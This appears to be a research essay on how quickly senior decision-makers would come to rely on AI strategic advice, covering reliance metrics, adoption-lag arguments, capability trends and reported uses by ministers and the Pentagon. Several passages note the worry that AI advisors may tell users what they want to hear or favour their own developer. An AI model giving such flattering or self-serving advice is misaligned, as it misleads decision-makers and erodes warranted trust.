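# How quickly senior decision-makers would come to rely on AI advice

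## What it means for a leader to rely on an AI advisor

An AI advisor is an AI system that a person consults about what to decide. A chatbot counts as one when a head of government asks it whether to accept a ceasefire, but not when an aide uses it to shorten a briefing paper. Strategic advice concerns choices with high stakes, few precedents and slow or unclear feedback, such as whether to join a war or release a powerful new AI model. AI systems may become able to give good strategic advice well before the people with power are willing or able to use it. The delay may differ between political leaders, military planners and AI company executives, who work under different rules and learn from their mistakes at different speeds.

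A leader relies on an AI advisor only if its advice changes her decision. Suppose a foreign minister must decide whether to withdraw her embassy's staff from a capital that rebels are approaching. She describes the situation to a chatbot that her ministry has provided on a secure laptop, reads the answer and keeps the staff in place, as she would have done without it. She had access to the system, meaning permission and the means to consult it, and she used it, but she did not rely on it. A survey that measured only whether ministers use AI would count her together with a colleague who reversed an order after reading the chatbot's answer.

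It also matters what the answer was. If the chatbot's output favoured keeping the staff in place, the minister had nothing to reverse, and her choice is no evidence about her reliance in either direction. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition. They take the level of reliance to be a conditional probability:

reliance = Pr(final choice = AI's choice, given that AI's choice ≠ the person's own choice)

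Measuring a minister's reliance on an AI requires recording her view before she consults it. If her view already matches the AI's advice, the measure is undefined, but agreement can still have an effect. Earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may look less closely at the reasoning behind it, so the minister could become more confident without having better grounds for her view.

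Trust is a different thing again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental studies and treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A person can distrust a system and have to rely on it all the same, or trust it highly without examining the particular advice in front of her. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor guide to what leaders would do. (Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, which is a further reason for caution in carrying their results over to cabinet ministers.)

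Trust is warranted when it rises and falls with the advisor's reliability on the question at hand. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) says that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust, so it is not enough for a trusted system to happen to be trustworthy. To test the minister's trust, one can ask whether it would fall if the system became worse at judging civil wars. If she trusts the system because it writes fluent diplomatic prose, her trust would survive the decline, and it was unwarranted even when the answers were right. Distrust can be warranted or unwarranted in the same way.

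A leader who follows the advice about as often as it deserves can still follow it on the wrong occasions. Suppose the minister and the system disagree ten times and the system has the better answer six times. She follows it six times, but on only three of the six occasions when it is right and on three of the four when it is wrong. She ends up with the better answer four times in ten, the same as if she had ignored the system. Guo and colleagues call the loss from choosing the wrong occasions discrimination loss, and separate it from reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. They object to the field's usual standard, which is to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, because it does not separate the difficulty of forming a true belief about how often the AI is right from that of judging whether to follow it in a given case. A minister who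 is mistaken about the system's general accuracy needs to see its past results. One who knows the results but still picks the wrong occasions may need more reason to study each case, or a clearer display of the evidence.

### The adoption lag

The adoption lag is the time from when an AI system could improve a leader's decisions to when the leader routinely relies on it. The lag matters because advice cannot guide a decision that has already been made. It matters more if AI progress is speeding up, because a lag of fixed length then produces a growing gap in capability. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) makes this point about the US government.

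The starting date for measuring a leader's lag is disputed, because people disagree about when an AI system would first improve strategic decisions. The date is uncertain even for forecasting, the part of advice that researchers can score most easily. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds extended the trend on ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, to estimate when the best AI systems would match superforecasters, people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Their estimate was May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028. Changing only the scale of the score had moved the central date by two months, and they caution that the interval covers uncertainty in fitting a straight line but not uncertainty about whether progress will stay on one. A leader who came to rely on such a system in June 2029 would have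 lagged by about three years if the early end of the interval is right and by about one year if the late end is.

Even if people agree on the date when AI matches superforecasters, they can disagree about whether the lag in leaders' reliance should be measured from then. Few ministers have a team of superforecasters, so a weaker system might improve on the advice they do have, and the lag would start earlier. A sceptic can reasonably argue that it starts later, because good advice requires more than good forecasts. Advice on whether to withdraw an embassy, for example, depends on what a withdrawal would signal to the host government, which ForecastBench does not test, as well as on whether rebels will reach the capital. A leader might also rely on a system before it can improve her decisions, in which case there is no lag and the problem is over-reliance.

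Several stages separate the two dates. A leader first needs permission and secure access. Vaintrob writes that in government this work includes procurement, staff training, hiring and vetting people with the right expertise, and changing complex and sensitive computer systems. The leader or her staff then try the system on questions where little is at stake. Over time, someone has to build up a record of its advice and compare it with what later happened. Consultation becomes routine when the leader or her staff ask for the system's view whenever a certain kind of decision comes up. Finally, the advice has to gain weight in the decision itself, and the minister with the laptop could consult the system for years without reaching this stage.

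These stages can overlap, so the lag can be shorter than their sum. Suppose a ministry needs twelve months to get secure access, six to run trials and eighteen to build a useful record, which is three years if each stage waits for the last. If officials start scoring the system on public questions the day they apply for clearance, the record is complete when the trials end, and the whole process takes eighteen months. This helps more the closer the public questions are to the secret ones the minister will ask. A leader impressed by one early answer may also give the system weight before any record exists. But the lag can also be longer than the sum, since a supplier may replace the model and the ministry would then have to redo part of the record.

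### Measuring the weight of advice and its accuracy

Psychologists study advice-taking with a simple procedure, the judge–advisor system. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a second estimate. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used it to compare advice from people with advice from algorithms, and measured the result as weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

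A weight on advice of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it outright. Say the foreign minister first estimates a 40% chance that the rebels reach the capital within a month. The system's estimate is 80%, and she revises hers to 50%. Her weight on advice is (50 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.25.

Whether that amounts to reliance depends on her threshold for action. If she would withdraw the staff at 60%, a weight of 0.25 leaves them in place, and only a weight of 0.5 or more would lead her to withdraw them. If her threshold is 45%, a weight of 0.25 is enough. Experiments that report weight on advice therefore measure changes in belief, which only sometimes lead to changes in decisions. The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. Guo and colleagues accept the same gap in their definition of reliance.

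Logg and colleagues' general rule for accuracy is to give advice from one randomly chosen person a weight of 0.5, which means moving halfway toward it. Participants in earlier experiments typically moved only 30–35% of the way. An advisor with a better record than the leader's own would deserve a weight above 0.5. An average weight can hide differences between people, however. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models advice-taking as a choice between rejecting the advice, adopting it fully and settling somewhere in between. An average weight of 0.25 in a cabinet of twelve could mean that every member moved a quarter of the way, or that three members adopted the advice and nine dismissed it. In the second case, the decision would depend heavily on whether the responsible minister was one of the three.

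The Brier score measures how accurate forecasts are. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of GJ Open, a public forecasting site, gives the example of a yes/no question on which someone forecast 70% and the event occurred, which scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one, and a person who always answers 50% to yes/no questions scores 0.5. Some researchers count only one of the two squared terms, which halves every score. Kučinskas and colleagues do this when they report 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.103 for the best AI systems at the time they wrote, which are equivalent to 0.172 and 0.206 on the scale from 0 to 2.

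A single score reveals very little about who forecasts better. If the rebels take the capital, the system's 80% forecast scores better, at 0.08 against 0.72 for the minister's first estimate of 40%. If they stop short, her estimate scores better, at 0.32 against the system's 1.28. Only a long run of questions would show which of them is the better forecaster, and strategic decisions rarely come in long runs.

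Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine, especially after seeing the machine err. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is labeled as coming from a machine. Automation bias means following a machine's output without the checking it needs. Logg and colleagues point out that the best-known experiments on aversion tested people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes, and that later writers wrongly took the finding to show a general dislike of algorithms. Appreciation is not always an error, because when people give all advice too little weight, giving a machine's advice a little more can bring them closer to the right weight.

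### How the three groups make decisions

The conditions for using the same AI advisor would differ between a ministry, a military headquarters and an AI company. Practice varies by country, military service and firm, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| | Political leaders | Military planners | AI company executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the decision | Civil servants, political aides, intelligence analysts | A planning staff, which develops options for the commander | The company's own researchers, lawyers and policy staff |
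| What they may disclose | Little of the intelligence, though legislatures and the press demand reasons | Little outside the chain of command, except to official inquiries | Little about unreleased models, though investors and regulators require some disclosure |
| Who can dismiss them | The head of government, the party, the legislature or the voters | Superior officers and civilian leaders | The board, unless a founder controls the votes |
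| How soon they learn the result | Days in a crisis, years for an alliance or a treaty | Hours in combat, perhaps never for a plan meant to deter | Weeks for a product launch, years for a research strategy |

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes the case in the first row in more detail for Britain. The research was done for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. The paper counts anyone whose contribution materially affects the outcome as a strategic decision-maker, including senior civil servants and the ministers who attend the National Security Council. Before an intelligence assessment reaches these people, analysts combine the sources and express the uncertainty in a few standard phrases. If the analysts used AI, they remain responsible for judging its error rates. The minister takes the assessment largely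 at face value and is accountable for what she does with it.

An AI advisor would not fit neatly into that division of labour, because its output bears on the minister's own part of the work. Hughes and colleagues studied a related question in a tabletop exercise on election security, in which 16 senior officials received fictitious findings from an imaginary machine-learning system. The officials wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret before taking high-stakes action, and they had more confidence in AI to detect that something had happened than to explain why. The exercise is weak evidence of how the same people would treat a current model, because it dates from January 2024, the officials knew that researchers were watching, and the imaginary system classified data and gave no advice. Their doubt about AI's ability to explain causes is still a problem for an AI advisor,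 since most strategic advice is a claim about what an action would cause.

The factor in the last row of the table limits how fast a record can accumulate in any of the three settings. An officer who plans air operations can compare advice with results within days, while one who writes plans for deterring a nuclear attack may retire before there is any result to judge the advice by. An executive falls between the two. She soon learns whether customers liked a new model, but she may not know for years whether the company released it too early.

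## Why some expect slow reliance, others fast, and others a rush in a crisis

Some people expect leaders to come to rely on AI advice slowly, because governments adopt most new technology slowly. Others expect it to happen fast, because a leader can open a chatbot without asking anyone. A third group expects very little to happen for years, until a crisis pushes governments to adopt AI in a hurry. Few of them estimate how many years it will take, so the best way to compare their arguments is by what each one assumes.

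### The slow case

Vaintrob makes the slow case for the US federal government. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments usually adopt new technology slowly, and the US government is already behind private firms on AI.
2. Most of the causes are old and will persist: too few technical staff, convoluted procurement, outdated computer systems, poor incentives and burdensome legal requirements.
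3. Technology firms get the best models early and have to use them well or lose to competitors. Success with one system also brings money and experience that make the next one easier to use.
4. AI capabilities are improving faster than linearly, so a government that stays a fixed time behind falls further behind in capability.
5. The gap between the government and the private sector will therefore probably widen.

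Her evidence that the government is behind comes mostly from job advertisements and surveys. Between 2017 and 2023, AI jobs rose from 0.5% to 2% of private-sector advertisements but stayed near 0.25% in the public sector. In late 2024, Amazon's cloud business surveyed 839 people who make IT decisions in government, education, healthcare and non-profits, and 12% said their organisation had adopted generative AI. Another survey found that more than 28% of US adults used it for work. The two survey figures are hard to compare because one is about organisations and the other is about individuals, and an official can use a chatbot for years before her department adopts one.

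The evidence on what causes slow adoption is more concrete. Advertised salaries for AI jobs are about 50% higher in private firms than in government, so agencies struggle to hire people who could choose and install a system. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, wanted to use an AI code editor called Cursor, but switched to another product because Cursor's maker had no plans to seek federal security approval for cloud services, which is slow and expensive to get. Staff also wanted an AI tool for navigating the agency's main portal, but the project would have taken several years because someone would have had to map every database and describe its contents by hand. An official who pushes such a project through takes the risk of failure and gets little reward if it works.

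Some of these obstacles matter less for advice than for other uses of AI. A foreign minister can ask an AI whether to withdraw her embassy's staff without anyone first mapping her ministry's databases. If her question contains intelligence, however, she needs a secure system, which has to go through procurement and security approval. The poor incentives affect advice directly, because an aide who puts a chatbot's recommendation into her briefing will have to answer for it if it turns out badly.

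The argument also applies unevenly to the three groups. By Vaintrob's count, the Department of Defense accounts for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, although it has historically made up less than half of federal IT spending. Military planners may therefore get access sooner than civilian officials, though a contract for some kind of AI is poor evidence that any commander takes advice from it. Almost none of the causes she lists apply to executives of AI companies, who employ the technical staff, own the models and do not have to buy them through a government tender. If these executives also turned out to be slow to rely on AI advice, the explanation would have to be something else, such as doubts about the advice or a reluctance to share the decision.

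Vaintrob says the gap could stop widening if AI adoption became a top national priority, AI progress stalled, or the government took more direct control of AI development. To apply to leaders, her argument must also assume that they will not rely on a system until their institutions have adopted it. People who expect fast reliance reject that assumption.

### How a fixed lag becomes a growing gap

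The claim that a fixed lag produces a growing gap can be put in numbers. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) supplies a measure of capability, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need for it, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the ratio between the newest systems and those that a lagging government uses is:

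capability gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

METR, a research non-profit, estimates that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, or every 89 days counting only models since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a doubling time of 4.7 months on AISI's cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate. AISI also reanalysed METR's software data at that success rate and got 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included.

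| Doubling time | Basis | Gap with a 12-month lag | Gap with a 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, since 2019 | 3-fold | 11-fold |
| 4.7 months | AISI, cybersecurity tasks since late 2024 | 6-fold | 34-fold |
| 4 months | AISI, using METR's data since late 2024 | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 17-fold | about 300-fold |

Suppose the length of task that AI systems can handle doubles every four months, and a ministry's system is always twelve months behind the newest ones. When the ministry's system can handle one-hour tasks, the newest systems can handle eight-hour tasks. A year later, the figures are eight hours and 64 hours. The difference has grown from seven hours to 56, but the ratio is still eight to one. The ratio grows only if progress speeds up, as it seems to have done since 2024.

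The calculated 64-fold gap applies to a ministry that keeps using old models. A minister who ignores AI for two years and then gets the newest model starts with no capability gap, though she has lost two years of advice and has no record of how good it would have been. A single slow start therefore does less harm than an approval process that takes two years for every new model.

The doubling times are also uncertain. AISI warns that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that two recent models had already beaten its 4.7-month trend. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take them eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. After publishing the 89-day figure, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours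 are unreliable with the current tasks, so the trend is hardest to read for the newest systems.

More importantly, task length does not measure the quality of advice. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can check most of the answers. METR found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. The minister's question about her embassy is messy, depends heavily on context and can't be checked by a computer. A system with an eight-fold lead in task length might give her much better advice, or no better advice. We can conclude only that a government one or two years behind would be consulting a much weaker system than its rivals in the fields where anyone has measured.

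### The fast case

The fast case begins with the leader herself and leaves her institution for later:

1. A leader can consult a chatbot on her own, without a new department, staff or budget.
2. She can do so privately, so she does not have to defend the source of an idea that she adopts.
3. A good advisor helps her get what she already wants, such as re-election or victory.
4. Once her rivals use such advisors, she is at a disadvantage without one.
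5. Once the public accepts that the advice is the best available, she can cite it to deflect blame, and she looks worse if she ignored it and things went wrong.
6. Reliance will therefore spread soon after AI advisors become credible.

Vaintrob's paper gives some support to this, even though she expects governments to be slow. She distinguishes individuals' use of AI assistants from deeper changes to how an institution decides, and most of the obstacles she describes slow the deeper changes. She also notes that employees of private firms are using AI without their managers' knowledge. Ministers and their aides could do the same. She attributes much of the military's interest in AI to the technology's effect on the balance of power, and she expects a similar rivalry inside government, where the agencies that use AI well could take on more work and responsibility.

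Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of AI, made the arguments about self-interest and blame in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, using the COVID-19 pandemic as his example. Local officials in Wuhan may have played down the first cases to protect their careers. Shulman suggests that if they had had an AI advisor their superiors also trusted, they could have followed its advice to report the outbreak and been safe from blame. National leaders would have had forecasts of how much an uncontrolled outbreak would hurt them politically. In the United States, an advisor could have told President Trump which delays to remove to get a vaccine before the election. Shulman thinks removing those delays would have been better policy anyway.

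His argument about blame concerns Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that paid for vaccines before trials had shown they worked. Politicians risk embarrassment if they fund a vaccine that fails, and voters rarely notice a vaccine that could have come sooner. Suppose a vaccine has a 70% chance of working, and voters give a leader 10 points of blame for funding a failure but only 2 for passing over a success. On average, she gets 0.3 × 10 = 3 points of blame if she funds it and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 if she doesn't, so she holds back. If everyone knows that a trusted advisor recommended the purchase, the blame for funding a failure might fall to 3 points and the blame for passing over a success might rise to 8. She then gets an average of 0.9 points if she funds the vaccine and 5.6 if she doesn't. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how public trust in an advisor could reverse a cautious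 leader's choice without changing her estimate of the odds.

A leader who consults a chatbot in secret cannot cite it when things go wrong, and voters cannot blame her for ignoring advice they never heard. Private use could therefore start early but stay shallow for a long time. The pressure Shulman describes begins only when the public trusts the advisor, and he does not claim that this would happen quickly. He gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI, and gets an answer that favours OpenAI. It would be reasonable to doubt that answer even if it were right. He says society may need to do a lot of work on ways to verify that AI advice is honest.

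Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, raised several objections. Some political questions may be unanswerable without experiments that nobody can run. Many people might distrust an AI with an excellent record, since they already judge badly whom to trust. Politics is also a contest for power, so the Democrats in 2020 might have asked their advisors how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman answered that some people forecast political and social questions better than others, so there is something for an AI to learn. He conceded that politicians, and the public even more so, may find it hard to tell who the better forecasters are, which weakens the case for fast reliance. The objection about power casts doubt on whether the results would be good for anyone but the politician, but it doesn't weaken the case for fast reliance, because a politician who wants to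 win has as much reason to consult a good advisor as one who wants to govern well.

### Advisors that let rivals coordinate

Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, imagines what could follow if AI advice spread to every government. His concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems and progress accelerates sharply. He argues that AI advisors would warn against this if it really was dangerous, and that humanity could coordinate around the warning, provided that three conditions hold:

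1. People trust AI systems and turn to them for advice.
2. The trust is well placed, because the systems consistently use reliable methods for finding out what is true and avoid deceiving themselves.
3. The systems reason from a shared foundation, so that different advisors, and the people they advise, can trust one another's reasoning.

In one of Goldhaber's scenarios, almost everyone in the world has such an advisor. People realise that others are hearing the same warning, and a large majority comes to demand a halt. In the other, every government listens to AI advisors, which explain the likely consequences of each move and suggest ways to verify an agreement. Goldhaber does not want anyone to build advisors that argue for a particular policy, because he says they would lose people's trust if developers wrote the answer in advance.

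Shared reasoning matters because restraint can be a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating, but only if the other side cooperates too. Suppose two governments can each hold back or race to build more powerful AI. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability, in one government's view, that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is the better choice if p is above two-thirds. Two governments that both see the danger may still race because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back. If each side knew that both sides' advisors reasoned in the same way, p could rise above two-thirds.

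This would fail if the advisors disagreed. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber's follow-up, warns that some groups might listen to cautious models while others race ahead, which would turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Say one government's advisor tells it that racing alone is worth 5. That government then expects to do better by racing, whatever its rival does, and its rival will race too if it knows this. The follow-up also warns that AI developers have an incentive to train away any concerns their systems might express about AI development, and that advisors may tell their users what they want to hear.

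This scenario requires more of leaders than the rest of the fast case does. Each government has to know that the others are receiving similar advice and taking it seriously, so secret consultation would not help. One fast adopter is not enough either, because progress depends on the slowest government that could still race, and that government may have all the procurement problems that Vaintrob describes. Goldhaber himself says that trust and shared reasoning depend on practices such as evaluation, auditing and shared institutions. Two rival governments would need several new institutions before they could treat a chatbot's advice as common ground, even if a single minister may need none to consult it.

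One of Goldhaber's own reasons for doubt is that building trustworthy advisors might take much longer than building smarter ones. He also assumes that the advice will be good, but worries that nobody will be able to check. A reader of the follow-up added that AI systems learn fastest where data and feedback are plentiful, as in games, mathematics and coding, and lag in philosophy and long-term strategy. Developers might fix this by making AI learn from as few examples as people do, but that could make AI much more capable in general. An advisor good enough to warn of an intelligence explosion might then arrive too late to help prevent one.

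### The rush after a shock

Vaintrob thinks that slow adoption could end abruptly. Her argument for this has six steps:

1. In ordinary times, the usual obstacles keep the government's adoption of AI slow.
2. Pressure to automate keeps building.
3. A conspicuous failure or a change in the administration's priorities suddenly makes adoption urgent.
4. Agencies in a hurry have less time for testing, security and building their own tools, and they may cut corners.
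5. The later this happens, the more capable and autonomous the AI systems will be, and the less able the government will be to oversee the companies that supply them.
6. A late rush is therefore more dangerous than gradual adoption.

Vaintrob's claim about suppliers rests on her expectation that a few companies will come to dominate frontier AI. An agency in a crisis with only one possible supplier can't refuse bad terms the way an agency with five could. Gradual adoption would let agencies hire experts and test systems while mistakes still do little harm. But Vaintrob adds that steady adoption could also get officials used to the risks and make them want more automation than the government can safely handle.

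When a reader asked why a conspicuous failure would make agencies want to adopt the technology that had just failed, she replied that she meant other failures, such as a foreign hack that embarrasses the administration or a terrorist attack that an agency was too slow to prevent. So whether a shock shortens or lengthens the lag depends on what people blame. The lag may end within weeks if they blame slow officials or old computers, but if they blame an AI system, leaders may ban AI advice for years and lengthen the lag.

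In a rush, decision-makers would come to rely on AI advice sooner, but with less reason to trust it. Suppose a ministry needs eighteen months to build a useful record of its AI advisor's performance. If rebels advance on the capital in the third month, the minister has to rely on the system without that record or do without its advice. She might be right to follow it, but she would have little basis for knowing when to do so, and nobody would have time to teach her during an evacuation.

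Vaintrob recommends that people outside the government prepare for the rush. Experts could stand ready to join agencies at short notice, and others could develop rules for rapid deployment and test the leading systems in advance. One reader doubted that this would save much time, since officials would still have to approve the tools and train their staff during the crisis. That objection applies more to ready-made software than to test results, which an official can read in an afternoon.

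### Objections to adopting sooner

Several readers of the paper disputed its conclusion that the government should adopt AI steadily and soon. One argued that officials who depend on AI systems would be reluctant to restrict the companies that make them. Similarly, he said, if Microsoft Office turned out to be dangerous, the government would be less likely to ban it because officials use it in their work. He also objected that government contracts would increase AI companies' revenue and so speed up AI development. Finally, he thought the government lacked the will to regulate AI rather than the competence, and that AI tools would not make it more willing.

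Vaintrob had listed versions of the first two risks in the paper. She writes that reliance on AI could weaken the government's oversight of AI companies, especially if a few firms dominate the market. She also writes that rival states might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own, and that government demand would attract investment and leave less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems. To limit these risks, she proposes that the government build its own capacity to test AI, keep decisions about buying from AI companies apart from decisions about regulating them, and avoid treating AI as a purely military technology. She accepts that these measures cannot remove the risks.

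In her replies to readers, she defended the overall balance. She argued that a government with no expertise of its own would be even more open to influence from AI companies, and that federal contracts would have little effect on the speed of development because private customers and investors matter much more to those companies. The second argument is more convincing for ordinary office tools than for military systems, where rival states may react to a contract's purpose and care little about its size.

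The critics also pointed out that Vaintrob gives reasons for thinking gradual adoption is safer than a late rush, but no cases of a government doing either. She said she would welcome more analysis, though this was one of the points she felt surest about. Her reasons are plausible for testing and security, which take time however many people work on them, but weaker for dependence, since a government that adopts AI early has longer to become dependent on it.

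### Where the forecasts part

The disagreement turns on five questions.

1. Does history repeat itself? The slow case assumes that leaders will take up AI advice much as they took up earlier analytic tools, such as operational research. The fast case assumes that AI is different because a leader can use it alone and in plain language. If leaders adopted the earlier tools mainly in wartime, that would favour the forecast of a rush.

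2. Do experienced decision-makers discount advice because it comes from a machine? If they do, access and regular use will not be enough. If they give machine advice as much weight as a good human advisor's, the fast case needs only access and a reason to ask.

3. Does the fear of blame deter leaders? Shulman expects trusted AI advice to protect them, while Vaintrob's account of incentives suggests that officials will avoid being the first to try it. Much depends on whether voters, superior officers or company boards punish a leader more for following a machine that was wrong or for ignoring one that was right.

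4. Does secrecy keep AI advisors away from the most important decisions? A minister can ask a public chatbot about a published treaty, but she cannot give it an intelligence report. If good strategic advice depends on secret facts, private use will not get far, and the lag will depend on procurement and security approval after all. An AI company's executives can run their own model on their own secrets, so this obstacle should delay them least.

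5. Can anyone build a record of an AI advisor's performance in time? Developers release new models every few months, so a leader may have to choose between an old model that she has reason to trust and a new one that is probably better. She may also refuse to act on a strategy that nobody can explain to her, however good the record. If a crisis comes before the record is ready, the forecast of a rush becomes more likely, and so does misplaced trust.

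## What political leaders, commanders and AI executives use AI for now

Several leaders have said publicly that they ask chatbots about their work, and more than half of the US Defense Department's staff have used the department's own chatbots. None of the cases below shows a leader changing a strategic decision because of AI advice. The cases differ in how strong the evidence is and in whether it shows access, use or reliance.

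| Who | Evidence | Stage it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ulf Kristersson, prime minister of Sweden | His own words in an interview | Use |
| Peter Kyle, British technology secretary until September 2025 | A press report | Use |
| Liz Kendall and Kanishka Narayan, who became British technology ministers that month | A reply to a freedom-of-information request; press reports of private use | Private use only |
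| US Senate staff | Official permission | Access |
| US Defense Department staff | Officials' counts of users | Use, mostly for routine work |
| William Taylor, a US Army commander in South Korea | His own words, which a spokesman later qualified | Use |
| Planners of US operations in Venezuela and Iran | Press reports | Use of an unknown kind |
| Heads of AI companies | A company's figure for research work | Access |

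### Political leaders

Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he used chatbots quite often, "if for nothing else than for a second opinion" (translated in Thanh Danh, *AI in government?*, 2025). He asks them what others have done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. He named ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat. UNN reports that his colleagues also used AI in their daily work.

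A researcher could tell Kristersson what other governments have done, and he could check the answer. When he asks whether to think the opposite, he wants an argument against his own view, which is much closer to advice. He would also be unusually easy to study, because he already has a view when he asks for a second opinion. His staff could write that view down before he opened the chatbot and compare it with what he decided. Without such a comparison, his remark is good evidence that he consults chatbots on policy but no evidence that an answer has ever changed a decision. The headline on Thanh Danh's article overstates his remark by describing him as turning to ChatGPT "for decisions".

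Euronews reports that the Swedish prime minister's use of chatbots drew criticism in Sweden. An editorial in the newspaper *Aftonbladet* accused him of joining a technological craze that economic elites were promoting. Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, worried that sensitive data might leak. The prime minister's spokesman, Tom Samuelsson, replied that he used chatbots for general considerations and gave them no sensitive information. That would address Fischer-Hübner's concern, but it would also limit how useful the advice could be, since a chatbot that lacks the secret facts can give only a general view.

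Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, had two other objections. She said that AI has no political opinions of its own and only rephrases the views in its training data. This matters less when Kristersson asks what others have done, because then he wants a summary of other people's views. She also said that the more he relied on AI for simple things, the greater the risk of overconfidence. That is plausible, because good answers to easy questions are weak evidence that AI will answer hard ones well, but she did not claim that he had become overconfident.

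The British cases show how much a minister's use of AI can depend on the individual. Tech.eu reports that Kyle used ChatGPT for policy advice and to ask which podcasts he should appear on. Kendall succeeded him as technology secretary in September 2025, and Narayan became AI minister the same month. In reply to a freedom-of-information request made in April 2026, the government stated that neither had used ChatGPT or any other AI chatbot for ministerial business since taking office. The lag before political leaders come to rely on AI may therefore start again with every reshuffle, or end abruptly if the next minister is an enthusiast.

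The reply leaves out private use, which both ministers have acknowledged. Kendall told the BBC that she used AI personally rather than at work, and Narayan, a former venture capitalist, uses ChatGPT for background information and what he called "core research". A minister's private reading is hard to separate from his official work. If Narayan asked a chatbot one evening how data centres get their electricity, and the next morning chaired a meeting on where to build them, the chatbot's answer could affect an official decision.

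AI can also influence ministers through their officials' work. A government spokesperson told Tech.eu that ministers do not personally use chatbots for official business, but that AI tools support the work they direct. One such tool, Consult, sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector. Consult analyses responses and does not advise ministers on what to decide, but its summaries can still change what they believe the public wants.

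The US Senate gave its staff permission to use chatbots in 2026, which shows that aides have access but not that senators use them. More is known about the executive branch, because agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, five times as many as in 2023. Many streamline back-office work, and others support benefits, health care and law enforcement. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still pilots or at an earlier stage. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies are exempt, and no agency has to report national security uses, so the inventories omit most of the decisions for which a leader would want strategic advice.

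The inventories would probably miss AI advisors even if nobody were exempt. In 2024, agencies had to flag certain systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, which is close to what reliance means here. In 2025, the government replaced this with a narrower "high-impact" category, for uses where the AI's output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Agencies put 445 uses, or 12.3% of the total, in that category. If an agency head moved halfway toward an AI's recommendation and then decided for herself, the AI would have significantly influenced the outcome, but she could fairly say that her own judgment was the principal basis.

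Agencies dropped the flag from 32 uses between the two years, in more than half of the cases because the output was not the principal basis for a decision. The 32 include systems that help FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. Agencies also apply the test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated systems as not high-impact if their output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection called some of its systems high-impact even though their output was not the sole basis. The number of high-impact uses is therefore a poor measure of how often AI changes what officials decide.

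Brookings also drew on interviews with current and former technologists at eight agencies, which suggest that many senior officials are behind their staff with AI. Some do not understand the technology or have no time to learn about it. Senior officials still affect how fast it spreads. Several technologists who had expanded a pilot project stressed that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. An official can give that support without asking an AI system for advice herself.

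### Military planners and commanders

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said the department had only 80,000 AI users that month. An official put the figure at 1.1 million less than two months after the launch (PubK, *Five Out of Six Military Branches Have Elevated GenAI.mil*), and Michael said it had reached 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). By September it was 1.7 million, out of a workforce of about three million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026).

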